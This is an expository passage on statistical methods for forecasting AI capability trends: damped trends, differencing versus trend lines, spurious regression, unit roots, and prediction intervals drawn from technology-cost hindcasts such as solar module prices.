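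Structural breaks are the third source of error, and the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry consider them the main cause of serious forecast failure in economics. Imagine a series that has hovered around 100 for years, and a model that expects half of any gap from 100 to close each year. The series drops to 80 and stays there. The model forecasts 90 for the next year, and 90 again for the year after, because it still has the old average built in. No change gives 80 both times and is right. A model can thus describe an economy well up to the break and then lose to a rule with no economics in it. Losing a forecasting contest does not show that the theory behind a model was wrong. (Mishandled trends cause some of these defeats too.)

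One remedy is to add part of the model's latest error to its next forecast, so that the forecast adjusts to a sudden shift. Castle and colleagues did this with one of their M4 methods, and its yearly forecasts improved slightly but consistently. When there has been no shift, the correction just adds noise.

The breaks that Epoch AI and METR reported in AI progress were changes in the growth rate, and starting a forecast from the latest value does little to correct for those. If growth rises from one doubling a year to two, a forecaster who starts from the latest value each year but still adds only one doubling will forecast one doubling too few every year.

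Combining forecasts helps with all of these problems. If one forecast is 10 too high and another is 6 too low, their average is only 2 too high. If they are 10 and 6 too high, the average is 8 too high, which is no worse than picking one of them at random. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods in M4 were combinations, and the top three teams in M5 all used equally weighted averages. Equal weights don't have to be estimated. But averaging cancels errors only if the forecasts err in different ways, and half a dozen AI forecasts that extend the same METR chart will mostly share the same errors.

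### What carries over to AI

M5's lesson applies least to AI forecasting. Its contestants had 1,913 days of data for a 28-day forecast, or 68 times the forecast horizon, while METR projected nearly five years ahead from six years of data. AI forecasters also can't pool thousands of parallel histories. Retailers can use variables they know in advance, such as the date of Easter in 2029, but the variables that would help forecast AI, such as developers' spending that year, are unknown.

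The yearly series in the earlier competitions are a closer match, with six-year horizons and, in M4, records as short as 13 observations. Results on these series suggest including a trend and keeping the method simple. But those results are averages over many series, and AI forecasters have only one. In the 1982 competition, Makridakis and colleagues found that accuracy varied far more with the series than with the method. The choice among reasonable methods therefore probably matters less than how predictable AI progress is, which no competition can measure.

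Then there is the choice of opponent. No change was a standard yardstick in the competitions, but for a strongly growing series it is much too weak. Suppose that an AI measure stood at 0, 2, 3 and 4.5 doublings in the years from 2019 to 2022, an average growth of 1.5 a year. At the end of 2022, an elaborate model predicts that growth will slow to one doubling a year. The growth baseline adds 1.5 doublings a year to the last value. All figures in the table are doublings since 2019:

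| Year | Actual | No change | Elaborate model | Last value plus average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 2024 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 2025 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Average error | | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The elaborate model's error is 60% lower than that of a no-change forecast, an improvement that would have been exceptional in any M competition. But its error is four times that of the growth baseline. Halving the growth, the technique that won M3, would have given an average error of 1.8 doublings, which is worse than the elaborate model's.

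Growth has to be averaged on a log scale. This series rose from 1 to about 23 in three years, or roughly 7 a year. Adding 7 a year gives a forecast of 44 for 2025, when the actual value is 724. Extrapolating the average number of doublings per year gives 512.

A forecaster must still decide how many years to average over. A longer window is better if growth has been steady. But if two years ago growth jumped from one doubling a year to two, a five-year average gives 1.4 doublings a year, 0.6 below the new rate. Someone who picks the window after seeing the outcomes can make the baseline look stronger or weaker, so the honest course is to fix the window beforehand or report results for both a long and a short one.

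By this standard, the best-known AI extrapolations, such as METR's calculation from o1's time horizon, are more or less the naive baseline themselves, so they have not beaten it. This is not a criticism, since simple rules have often held up. More elaborate proposals, such as an S-curve or a faster-than-exponential curve, add at least one parameter to estimate from a very short record, so anyone who proposes one should first show that it beats the growth baseline on data not used to fit it.

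## How should the trend be removed before forecasting?

The growth baseline adds past growth to the latest value. A regression like METR's instead extends a fitted line, which may lie well above or below the latest value. These methods remove the trend in different ways, and the choice between them affects both the forecast and its stated uncertainty.

Statisticians remove trends because many forecasting models describe how a series moves around a constant average. Such a model might capture a tendency for one unusually high month to follow another. A series that keeps growing has no constant average, so the forecaster takes the trend out, models what remains, and adds the trend back to the forecast. When a series grows as fast as measures of AI progress do, the trend makes up nearly all of the forecast.

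### A line or differences

One method fits a line, *a* + *bt*, and subtracts it, leaving only the errors. The other is differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the last one, *y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁, leaving the drift plus a shock. Subtracting a line suits a deterministic trend and differencing suits a random walk with drift, so choosing a method also means deciding whether shocks fade.

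Suppose that the line fitted to an AI measure stands at 8 doublings today, the latest model scored 9, and growth is 2 doublings a year. In two years the line will stand at 8 + 4 = 12. Differencing starts from the latest model and gives 9 + 4 = 13, which is twice as high. The table adds 80% prediction intervals, assuming that the growth rate is known and that the errors around the line and the yearly shocks both have a standard deviation of half a doubling:

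| Years ahead | Fitted line | Differencing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 (11.4 to 12.6) | 13 (12.1 to 13.9) |
| 5 | 18 (17.4 to 18.6) | 19 (17.6 to 20.4) |
| 10 | 28 (27.4 to 28.6) | 29 (27.0 to 31.0) |

At two years, the intervals from the line and from differencing barely overlap, so two forecasters with the same data nearly contradict each other. At ten years, the line's interval lies entirely inside the one from differencing. The central forecasts are still one doubling apart, but the two methods now disagree mainly about uncertainty. The top of the interval is 2.4 times the bottom for the line and about 17 times the bottom for differencing.

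The better forecast depends on where the extra doubling came from. If the latest model happened to suit the test's tasks, the advantage will probably disappear with the next model, and the line will forecast better. Differencing will forecast better if the doubling came from a new training method that every later model will also use, because the gain is then permanent. AI scores surely contain both kinds of surprise. If half of a typical surprise lasts, the best forecast for two years ahead is 12.5.

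Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, treat US output as the sum of a lasting part and a temporary part. They warn that a single series can't reveal how the shocks to the two parts are related. To show how badly a trend line can fail, they fitted one line to output per person in the 1950s and another to the 1960s, then extended both to 1987. The two forecasts weren't close to each other or to the actual figure, and the intervals around them were no guide to where output ended up.

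### Why Box-Jenkins forecasts were poor

The Box-Jenkins method removes trends by differencing. In *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology* (1997), Makridakis and Hibon tried to find which of the method's steps made its forecasts less accurate than those of simpler methods. On the 111 series that analysts had modelled by hand for the 1982 competition, a program that chose models automatically was about as accurate as the analysts, so Makridakis and Hibon could run it on all 1,001 series and change one step at a time.

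Seasonally adjusting the data first helped a little, as did taking logarithms. The treatment of the trend mattered most, and Makridakis and Hibon concluded that differencing was the main problem. But when they removed the trend by fitting a straight line instead, accuracy hardly changed. Differencing was slightly more accurate at short horizons and the straight line at long ones, and most of these gaps in accuracy were not statistically significant.

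Weakening the trend as it extended into the future worked better. Four ways of doing this were tested, and all four consistently beat differencing and, with only a few exceptions, the straight line. One of the four dropped the trend and forecast a flat line. The problem therefore seems to lie more in projecting the whole trend forward, which differencing and the straight line both do, than in differencing itself. When the trend was handled as in the best simple methods, the rest of the Box-Jenkins model did slightly better than those methods.

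The line's advantage at long horizons in this test is weak support for using a line to forecast AI five years ahead. Only the monthly series had forecasts more than eight periods ahead, so the advantage at 15 to 18 periods was at 15 to 18 months.

### Damped trends

The best-known way to weaken a trend comes from Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*. They added a damping parameter, *φ*, to Holt's method. With *l* for the smoothed level and *b* for the smoothed growth, the forecast for *h* periods ahead is:

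*ŷ* = *l* + (*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*ʰ) × *b*

If *φ* is 1, growth continues at the same rate, and if it is 0, the forecast is flat. At 0.9, each year's growth is 10% smaller than the last. If the current level is 9 doublings and growth is 2 doublings a year, the forecast is 12.4 in two years and 20.7 in ten, compared with 13 and 29 when *φ* is 1. The forecast never passes 27, because the yearly gains add up to at most 18 doublings.

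Gardner recalls worrying about over-forecasting demand for repair and maintenance parts, which leads to excess stocks. On the 1,001 competition series, the damped method was more accurate than methods that extended a linear trend, particularly at long lead times. Many of those series had erratic trends that soon faded, so a method that damps trends had an advantage.

Damping has a large effect on the forecast dates of AI milestones. The eight doublings between o1's time horizon and a month of work take a little under five years at METR's constant growth rate. If growth shrinks by 10% a year, they take about seven years. If it shrinks by 20% a year, they never happen, because total growth never reaches seven doublings. We can't tell from a short record of steady growth which rate of damping to use. Fitting *φ* to such a record would give a value close to 1, so anyone who wants stronger damping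 needs other evidence for it.

That evidence could be the chance that the trend will end. McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, looked for a theoretical reason to damp the trend and built a model in which the trend's coefficient is random. In a simple case, growth has a 10% chance each year of stopping for good. Average growth across the possible futures then shrinks by 10% a year, as it does in a damped forecast with *φ* = 0.9.

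No single future follows that average. In METR's case, growth would have a 59% chance of lasting the five years needed to reach a one-month time horizon on schedule. Otherwise, AI would never reach it. The damped forecast of seven years would be wrong either way. Damping can give a sensible average level for a given year but a misleading date for reaching a threshold.

Damping also misleads when growth is persistent and large compared with the yearly noise, as AI's has been, or when growth is speeding up. The breaks that Epoch AI and METR reported were both accelerations, and a damped forecast made just before either would have been even further below the outcome than an undamped one. A forecaster who expects money or electricity to run short would do better to model that limit directly, because damping slows growth from the first year, even if the shortage is expected much later.

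### What happens when the trend stays in

If the trend stays in, two unrelated series can appear closely related. *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009) recounts how the statistician Udny Yule demonstrated this in the 1920s by shuffling playing cards to produce unrelated series of random numbers. The correlations between the series were close to zero, but the correlations between their running totals were often close to one.

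Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 values long and without drift, and regressed one member of each pair on the other. A standard test at the 5% level should have found a relationship in about five of the pairs by chance, but it found one in about three-quarters of them. The usual threshold for significance is a *t*-statistic (the estimated slope divided by its standard error) of about 2, but they calculated that it should have been 11.2 for these series. In further simulations with five unrelated explanatory series instead of one, 96% of the regressions were falsely significant.

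The test fails because it treats the 50 values as 50 separate pieces of evidence. A random walk that has risen tends to stay high for a while, so each value is usually close to the one before. If both series happen to end higher than they began, the regression counts that one coincidence dozens of times.

When Granger and Newbold ran the same regressions on the changes, the share of false findings fell to between 2% and 10%. They also cite a regression of British consumption from 1947 to 1962 on the money stock and one category of spending. R², the share of the variation that a regression accounts for, was 0.99 for the levels but −0.03 for the yearly changes, so the regression explained nothing about the changes. R² could fall below zero because the version they used subtracts a little for each explanatory variable.

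Neighbouring errors that resemble each other are a warning sign, and the Durbin-Watson statistic measures how similar they are. It is about 2 when each error is unrelated to the last, and close to 0 when the errors barely change from one period to the next. For the consumption regression it was 0.59 in levels and 2.21 in changes. Granger and Newbold held that a very low value means the equation is wrong, however high its R².

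### What an R² of 0.98 means

A random walk can appear to have a trend when it is regressed on time, even if the two are unrelated. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, showed that regressing a random walk without drift on the date gives an R² of around 0.44, regardless of the series' length. Stock and Watson found a similar result in 1,000 artificial series of 150 values. The median R² was 0.42, and a conventional test at the 10% level found a trend in 91% of the series, although none had one.

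Subtracting a fitted line from a random walk also creates cycles that were never there. In *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (1981), Nelson and Kang calculated that what remains appears to follow a cycle lasting 0.83 times the length of the record. In a six-year record of time horizons, that cycle would last about five years. So a run of recent models above the fitted line doesn't by itself show that progress has sped up.

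*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that METR's regression of log time horizon on release date has an R² of 0.98. This is good evidence that time horizons rose a great deal compared with the scatter around the line, but it doesn't show that they will return to the line after a shock. A random walk, in which shocks are permanent, would typically also give an R² of about 0.98 over six years if it had a drift of 1.7 doublings a year and yearly shocks of 0.6 doublings, because the drift would add much more variation than the shocks.

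A high R² also doesn't show that the slope has been stable. Suppose a measure doubles once a year for three years and then twice a year for the next three, so that its cumulative doublings are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. A straight line through these values has an R² of 0.97 and a slope of 1.5 doublings a year, although growth was never 1.5. If growth continues at two doublings a year, the line's forecast for three years after the last value will be slightly more than two doublings too low, or less than a quarter of the true value.

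### Compute, scores and the test on changes

Training compute and capability scores have both risen steeply, so their levels are bound to correlate. Drift worsens the problem Granger and Newbold found. Ventosa-Santaulària's review reports that for unrelated random walks with drift, R² approaches 1 as the record gets longer, and the *t*-statistic grows in proportion to its length. Whelan explains in *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration* that the estimated slope is then the ratio of the two drifts.

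If compute grows fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings, and time horizons grow by 1.7 doublings, a regression of time horizon on compute will give about 0.7 doublings of time horizon per doubling of compute. Any other quantity that grew fivefold a year would give the same figure. Laboratory scaling experiments are good evidence that compute improves models, but this regression can't measure by how much, because the 0.7 also includes the effects of better training methods and everything else that improved over the same years.

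A more demanding test is whether the changes move together, meaning that scores rise faster than usual when compute does. Suppose compute rises by 2, 3, 2 and 3 doublings in four successive years, and the best score rises by 1, 1, 2 and 2 doublings. The R² between the levels is 0.97, but the correlation between the yearly changes is zero, because the score rises by an average of 1.5 doublings both in the years when compute grows by 2 and in the years when it grows by 3.

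A zero like this doesn't prove there is no link. Stock and Watson built an artificial economy in which people spend exactly their long-run income, so an extra pound of it leads to an extra pound of spending. Measured income also includes temporary ups and downs that people ignore. Regressing changes in spending on changes in measured income typically gave an effect of about 0.33, because much of the change in income was temporary. Regressing levels gave 0.94, close to the true value of 1.

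Errors in compute estimates and delays between training a model and releasing it would weaken the link between changes in compute and changes in AI performance in the same way. The test also works only if the growth rate of compute varies. If compute had grown exactly fivefold every year, there would be no fast and slow years to compare. With ten yearly changes, a correlation must exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would detect only a strong link.

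Levels are informative when two series share a trend, a relationship econometricians call cointegration. Each series may wander without limit, but some weighted difference between them keeps returning to a constant average, as the difference between income and spending did in the artificial economy. To check this for compute and scores, a forecaster would need a record long enough to show this difference leave its average and return repeatedly. Ventosa-Santaulària notes that the standard test can also find cointegration where there is none if the series have drifts or breaks. Granger and Newbold advised building models of both the levels and the changes, and interpreting the results together.

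### Can a test choose the method?

In principle, a statistical test could settle whether to use a line or differences. Write *u* for a series' distance from its trend line, and suppose that a fraction *ρ* of this distance carries over from each year to the next:

*u*ₜ = *ρu*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

If *ρ* is 0.5, half of a shock remains after one year and a quarter after two. If *ρ* is 1, shocks never fade, and the series has a unit root. David Dickey and Wayne Fuller developed the standard test for a unit root in the 1970s. It treats *ρ* as 1 unless the data clearly show the series returning to its trend line.

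A return to the trend line is very hard to see in a short record. Suppose that *ρ* is 0.8 and a new training method lifts capability one doubling above the line. Five years later, a third of that doubling would remain, compared with all of it under a unit root, a difference of two-thirds of a doubling. But yearly shocks of 0.6 doublings alone would typically move a random walk by 1.3 doublings over those five years, which is enough to hide the difference. Testing more models within the same five years hardly helps, because the lift takes years to fade.

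The test will therefore usually fail to reject a unit root in a short AI series, whether or not there is one. Farmer and Lafond (2015) had the same difficulty with technology costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* They judged that most of their series, often only 15 or 20 values long, were much too short for these tests. They preferred the random walk partly because it forecast costs better on average.

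A century of data has not settled whether economic output has a unit root, as a random walk does, or varies around a trend. In 1982, Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 American economic series covering 60 to 100 years and could reject a unit root only for unemployment. DeLong and Summers (*On the Existence and Interpretation of the "Unit Root" in U.S. GNP*, 1988) used a century of revised figures and rejected a random walk for output per person in favour of a fixed trend line. Cheung (*Aggregate output dynamics in the twentieth century*) found that a growth trend with occasional shifts fitted the output of the seven largest rich economies better than a unit root did.

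If a series returns quickly to its trend line but the line changes slope, the Dickey-Fuller test tends to indicate a unit root, meaning that shocks never fade, even though they do. This is a particular problem for AI capability scores, which have one or two reported breaks in only a few years of data. A unit root found in them might just reflect a change in slope when reasoning models arrived.

Since the test can't settle the matter, the choice should depend on which mistake would do more harm. Suppose a forecaster has ten yearly values and wants an 80% interval for five years ahead. If the series is really a random walk with drift and the forecaster fits a line, the interval will contain the outcome less than half the time, because the line tilts towards the accumulated shocks and makes the errors around it look small. If the series really returns to a line and the forecaster uses differencing,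 the interval will contain the outcome more than 95% of the time. That interval is wider than necessary, but planning for too wide a range of AI outcomes is usually safer than planning for too narrow a range. Unless there is good evidence that shocks to AI progress fade, differencing is the better default for the interval, even where the line gives a similar central date.

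## How well have cost trends in other technologies predicted the future?

The cost records of other technologies can show how far random-walk forecasts usually miss, which a short AI record can't. Farmer and Lafond made thousands of forecasts of these costs from past dates and compared them with the actual costs. Many of the forecasts were far off, but the typical error grew predictably with how far ahead they looked, so the same method can put a prediction interval around a new forecast. For a series like AI's, the top of the interval five years ahead is more than a thousand times the bottom.

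### 6,391 forecasts from past dates

Farmer and Lafond generalize Moore's law to the claim that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Their data give one cost or price a year for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record.

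Each hindcast used six years of data, which contain five yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond averaged the changes to estimate the drift, then extended the last value at that rate for up to 20 years. They moved the starting date forward by a year and repeated this until they had 6,391 forecasts. They chose short windows to leave more years for testing. With windows of up to 16 changes, the errors shrank about as much as expected if each technology's drift were constant. That is encouraging for trend extrapolation, although this check could only use the longer series.

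The 6,391 forecasts overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer separate tests. A 79-year series on American milk accounts for 1,270 of the forecasts, about a fifth. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they gave every technology equal weight. To allow for the overlap, they also simulated the dataset thousands of times, made the same overlapping forecasts on the simulated series, and checked whether the real errors resembled the simulated ones.

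### How the error grows

A random-walk forecast can miss because new shocks arrive after the forecast date or because the forecaster's estimate of the drift was wrong. Write *τ* for the number of years ahead, *m* for the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and *K* for the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The expected squared error is *K*² times a factor *A*:

*A* = *τ* + *τ*²/*m*

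The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

The second term comes from the error in the estimated drift, which has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast repeats the same mistake every year, so after *τ* years the mistake is *τ* times as large and its variance *τ*² times as large. With Farmer and Lafond's five-change windows, this term soon dominates:

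| Years ahead | Future shocks (*τ*) | Error in the drift (*τ*²/5) | *A* | Typical error (√*A*, in units of *K*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 10 |

Dividing each error by *K*√*A* puts all technologies and horizons on one scale. The yearly noise is about 5% for Japanese beer and 38% for DRAM, a type of memory chip. One year ahead, a beer price 12% above the forecast is as surprising as a DRAM price 2.3 times the forecast, because both miss by two typical errors. If the model is right, all the rescaled errors should follow the same Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve because the forecaster must also estimate *K* from a few data points.

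The errors grew in a pattern that matched the formula well, but the squared errors were about twice what independent shocks would produce.

### Shocks that continue into the next year

Farmer and Lafond's remedy was to let part of each shock recur a year later. With *b* for the drift and *v* for a new shock, the yearly change becomes:

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = *b* + *v*ₜ + *θv*ₜ₋₁

If the autocorrelation parameter *θ* is 0.63, a shock that lowers cost by 10% this year lowers it by about another 6% next year. Its final effect is 1.63 times its initial one. For forecasts made in the same simple way as before, the factor *A* then becomes:

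[−2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²) × *A*] / (1 + *θ*²)

With *θ* at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual errors at almost every horizon from one to 20 years, and the rescaled errors followed the expected distribution. The data were strongly inconsistent with a *θ* of zero.

The evidence for some autocorrelation is stronger than the evidence for the specific value of 0.63. Farmer and Lafond chose that value because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones, so the good match partly reflects their choice. When they instead estimated *θ* from the individual series and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, which was also inconsistent with the forecast errors. The two values may differ because some technologies' drifts changed during the record. Changing drifts make long forecasts worse, and a high *θ* can account for the extra error even if autocorrelation didn't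 cause it.

In a follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) set the parameter to 0.23 in the same kind of model. They also tried to choose it by matching forecast errors, but the value they got depended on the length of the window and the longest forecast horizon they included. They took this as a sign that the model was wrong in some respect.

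### Optimism and fast technologies

At long horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than the forecasts implied. Farmer and Lafond could not distinguish this bias from chance up to 11 years ahead, and they had fewer technologies to test beyond that. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 comparison that found the opposite error in forecasts for six energy technologies. All the methods, including versions of Moore's law, tended to predict slower cost declines than occurred. So no correction in either direction is dependable for a forecast of a few years.

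More consistently, the technologies that improved fastest were the least predictable. Across the 53 technologies, yearly noise was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. This relationship accounted for 87% of the variation in noise. The cost of milk fell by 2% a year with noise of about 2%, while the cost of DNA sequencing more than halved in a typical year with noise of about a factor of two. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern, but they suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast progress amplifies fluctuations.

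Fast progress makes a technology's future level harder to predict, but not necessarily the date it will reach a given level. If noise and drift both double, the error in the predicted level doubles, but the technology also improves twice as fast, so the error in the predicted date stays the same.

### Did the choice of technologies flatter the method?

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen. These included crude oil, petrol, maize, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Farmer and Lafond chose which technologies to drop using each one's full record, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict, which a real forecaster could not have seen.

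Selecting products because their prices fell over the whole record can make a useless trend look useful. If the prices of 100 products moved randomly with no drift, about ten would pass a test for falling prices at the 10% level by luck. Because those ten got cheaper over the whole record, an early fall in price would often be followed by a later one, and a hindcast would seem to have predicted it.

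Luck can't explain most of the 53, though, because only about seven of the 66 technologies should have passed if none had really been improving. The dropped technologies also weren't necessarily forecasting failures. The formula for the error doesn't depend on the drift, so it could have fitted a price that wandered around a constant level, or rose steadily, just as well. Leaving out technologies would be damaging if they had improved for several years and then stopped.

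Farmer and Lafond also removed a random half of the 53 technologies, 10,000 times, and the errors still grew in the same way. This is good evidence that a few odd series did not produce the result. The test can't show how the technologies excluded from the dataset would have behaved, because every random half comes from the same 53.

The data were probably selected more strongly before the 13 were dropped. Lafond and colleagues point out that the database consists of examples earlier researchers had published, which probably biases it strongly. People tend to publish cost curves for products that got cheaper and stayed on the market. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Many of those series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the chemical industry's raw materials. Hindcasts on those series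 therefore exclude one of the century's largest breaks in chemical costs.

AI forecasters face a similar problem. They extrapolate AI's progress because it has been fast, but nobody yet knows whether AI belongs with the technologies that kept improving. A fairer test would choose technologies based only on their first five or six years and then follow all of them, including those that stalled or disappeared.

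### Time or production?

In 1936, Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building aeroplanes fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. People often take this pattern, known as Wright's law, as evidence of learning by doing. Under Wright's law, progress depends on how much people have built, rather than only on the date as in Moore's law.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six laws for predicting technology costs by hindcasting 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law in which cost depends on the current year's production did worse at short horizons. Another, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The differences between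 technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws, which resembles what Makridakis and colleagues found in their first forecasting competition.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison of Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies, using yearly changes. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. It had a considerable advantage because the test used the true future production, much as Meese and Rogoff had used the true future inputs in their exchange-rate models. Someone forecasting in real time would have to predict production as well.

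Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, and Moore's law, which relates it to time, give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially. In Lafond and colleagues' solar data, cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years, and each doubling cut the module price by 23%. Together, these imply that the price falls by about 11% a year, the same rate as a trend fitted to price over time. Cumulative production also grows more steadily than annual production, because adding up past years smooths out most of the fluctuations. If production grows by 10% a year, give or take ten percentage points, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about two points. The data therefore contain few unusually fast or slow years that could help show whether cost depends on production or on time.

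Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative production starts to grow half as fast, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall half as fast, while Moore's law predicts no change. Even a good fit to Wright's law doesn't prove that production causes the savings, since lower prices also lead people to buy more. AI has the same ambiguity because its capabilities have improved while developers spent more and more on computing. Extrapolating a trend fitted to dates therefore implicitly assumes that spending will keep growing roughly as it has.

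### The solar forecast, twelve years on

Farmer and Lafond published a forecast of solar module prices that can now be checked. They started from $0.82 per watt in 2013 and used a drift of −0.10 a year and noise of 0.15, based on 33 yearly changes. Their model gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, after inflation.

For 2025, the same settings give a central price of about $0.34 per watt in 2025 dollars, with a 95% interval from $0.07 to $1.67. Actual prices were below the central forecast but inside the interval. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, an International Renewable Energy Agency report, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) put the 2025 average in Europe at $0.15 for high-efficiency modules and $0.27 for bifacial ones, which collect light on both sides and dominate the market. The comparison is approximate because Farmer and Lafond used average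 selling prices collected by consulting firms, whereas the usual long-run series switches to European benchmark prices from 2010, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price*.

The forecast was right about the direction and rough size of the change, unlike a forecast of no change. But the top of its interval was about 25 times the bottom, so checking whether the outcome fell within it was not a demanding test.

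The path to the 2025 price was also much less smooth than the model would predict. Module prices fell by 50% in 2023 alone, according to pv magazine's *ITRPV says solar module prices fell 50% in 2023* (2024). With a drift of −0.10 and noise of 0.15, that drop is nearly four standard deviations from the expected change, and a bell curve would produce one that large about once in 25,000 years. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of such extreme shocks in their pooled errors. The extreme ends of an interval that assumes bell-shaped noise may therefore be unreliable, even for a technology with a long record.

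Technical progress explains only part of the fall in module prices. Dardour and colleagues attribute the low prices to excess factory capacity and intense competition, which pushed Chinese companies to sell modules near or even below production cost. Prices began rising again in early 2026.

Nagy and colleagues' central forecast for the cost of solar electricity from home systems was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030. They put the cost for large plants at about two-thirds of that, which implies 4 cents in 2020, or between 5 and 6 cents in 2025 money. Dardour and colleagues report a global average of 6.1 cents for new large plants in 2020, so the forecast was close.

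The trend has been less accurate since then. It implies a little over 3 cents for large plants in 2025, but the average was 4.4 cents, almost unchanged since 2023. Modules kept getting cheaper, but in the markets that Dardour and colleagues examined, everything other than modules and inverters made up nearly two-thirds of installation costs in 2025. Higher financing costs in China also kept the global average up. A forecast can be right about a component and too optimistic about the product that contains it. An AI forecaster who extrapolates from one measurable skill to the automation of whole jobs risks the same mistake.

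### An interval for AI

Suppose someone has five years of data on an AI score, recorded as ten half-yearly changes. The score doubles every six months on average, and the noise in each change is half a doubling. These are round numbers for illustration, and the growth is somewhat faster than METR's original trend in time horizons.

Two years is four steps, so the central forecast is four doublings, or 16 times today's score. The error factor is *A* = 4 + 4²/10 = 5.6, and a typical error is 0.5 × √5.6, or about 1.2 doublings. For a 95% interval, this would be multiplied by 1.96 if the noise were known, but because the noise is estimated from ten changes, the multiplier is 2.26, from Student's *t* distribution. The interval therefore extends 2.7 doublings either way, a factor of about 6. If *θ* is 0.63, it extends 3.4 doublings, a factor of about 11.

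At five years, *A* is 10 + 10²/10 = 20, and half of the squared error now comes from the estimate of the drift. The interval is a factor of about 33 either way with independent shocks, about 60 with *θ* at 0.23 (the value from Lafond and colleagues' paper), and about 105 with *θ* at 0.63.

| Years ahead | Central forecast (today = 1) | 95% interval, independent shocks | 95% interval, *θ* = 0.63 |
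|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 2.5 to 100 | 1.5 to 170 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 31 to 34,000 | 10 to 108,000 |

A threshold eight doublings away, like METR's one-month time horizon when measured from o1, would take four years to reach at the central rate. With *θ* at 0.63, the top of the interval passes it after a little over two years and the bottom after nearly ten. The bottom of the five-year interval is still about tenfold growth, so a forecaster can be this uncertain and still be confident that the score will rise.

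Farmer and Lafond's autocorrelation may not apply to AI scores. They estimated it from yearly data, in which many prices are averages over the year. Averaging a random walk gives neighbouring changes a correlation of up to 0.25, even when the underlying shocks are independent. A *θ* of 0.63 implies a correlation of 0.45, so averaging could account for a good part of it. AI scores are tied to release dates, so they aren't affected by this averaging. But developers copy one another's successful methods, which could create autocorrelation by spreading a single advance over several half-years. The formula with autocorrelation is also only approximate when it uses as few as ten changes.

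The calculation allows for future shocks and for errors in the estimated drift and noise, but not for errors in measuring the latest model. If that model's score is one doubling too high, every later forecast will be too. The calculation also leaves out doubts about whether the score and the threshold mean much in practice.

The model also omits changes in the growth rate. The hindcasts include any such breaks in the 53 technologies, so a *θ* chosen to match their errors makes some allowance for similar breaks, but none for AI systems taking over AI research or a sudden loss of funding. If the growth rate halved immediately after the forecast, the score after five years would be five doublings, or a factor of 32, below the central forecast. That is nearly the distance from the central forecast to the bottom of the interval for independent shocks.

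### Does AI belong with these technologies?

One reason to include AI is that the 53 technologies are already very varied. A method that works for both beer and transistors doesn't seem to require much knowledge of how either improves. The data also have flaws that AI forecasters will recognise. Farmer and Lafond included television sets even though later sets were much better, and they say that dropping every questionable series would have left little to study. They expect better units to make forecasts more accurate.

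But those cost series at least have a consistent unit. A dollar per watt or per kilowatt-hour means roughly the same thing throughout the record, and Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its functional unit had stayed the same. A capability score has no such unit. Suppose one index scores AI models from four successive years at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores the same models at 1, 4, 9 and 16. Both rank the models in the same order, so neither is more correct on rank alone. The first rises steadily, while the gains in the second grow every year, so a forecaster who extrapolates the yearly changes will get different predictions from each. The shape of a cost curve is harder to change, because choosing a different currency or quantity only multiplies every value by a constant.

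METR's time horizon is less arbitrary, since hours of human work are a real unit. However, the tasks differ at each length, so doubling the horizon from one minute to two may require very different improvements from doubling it from 100 hours to 200. By contrast, a watt of solar capacity is the same product whether it costs $2 or $1.

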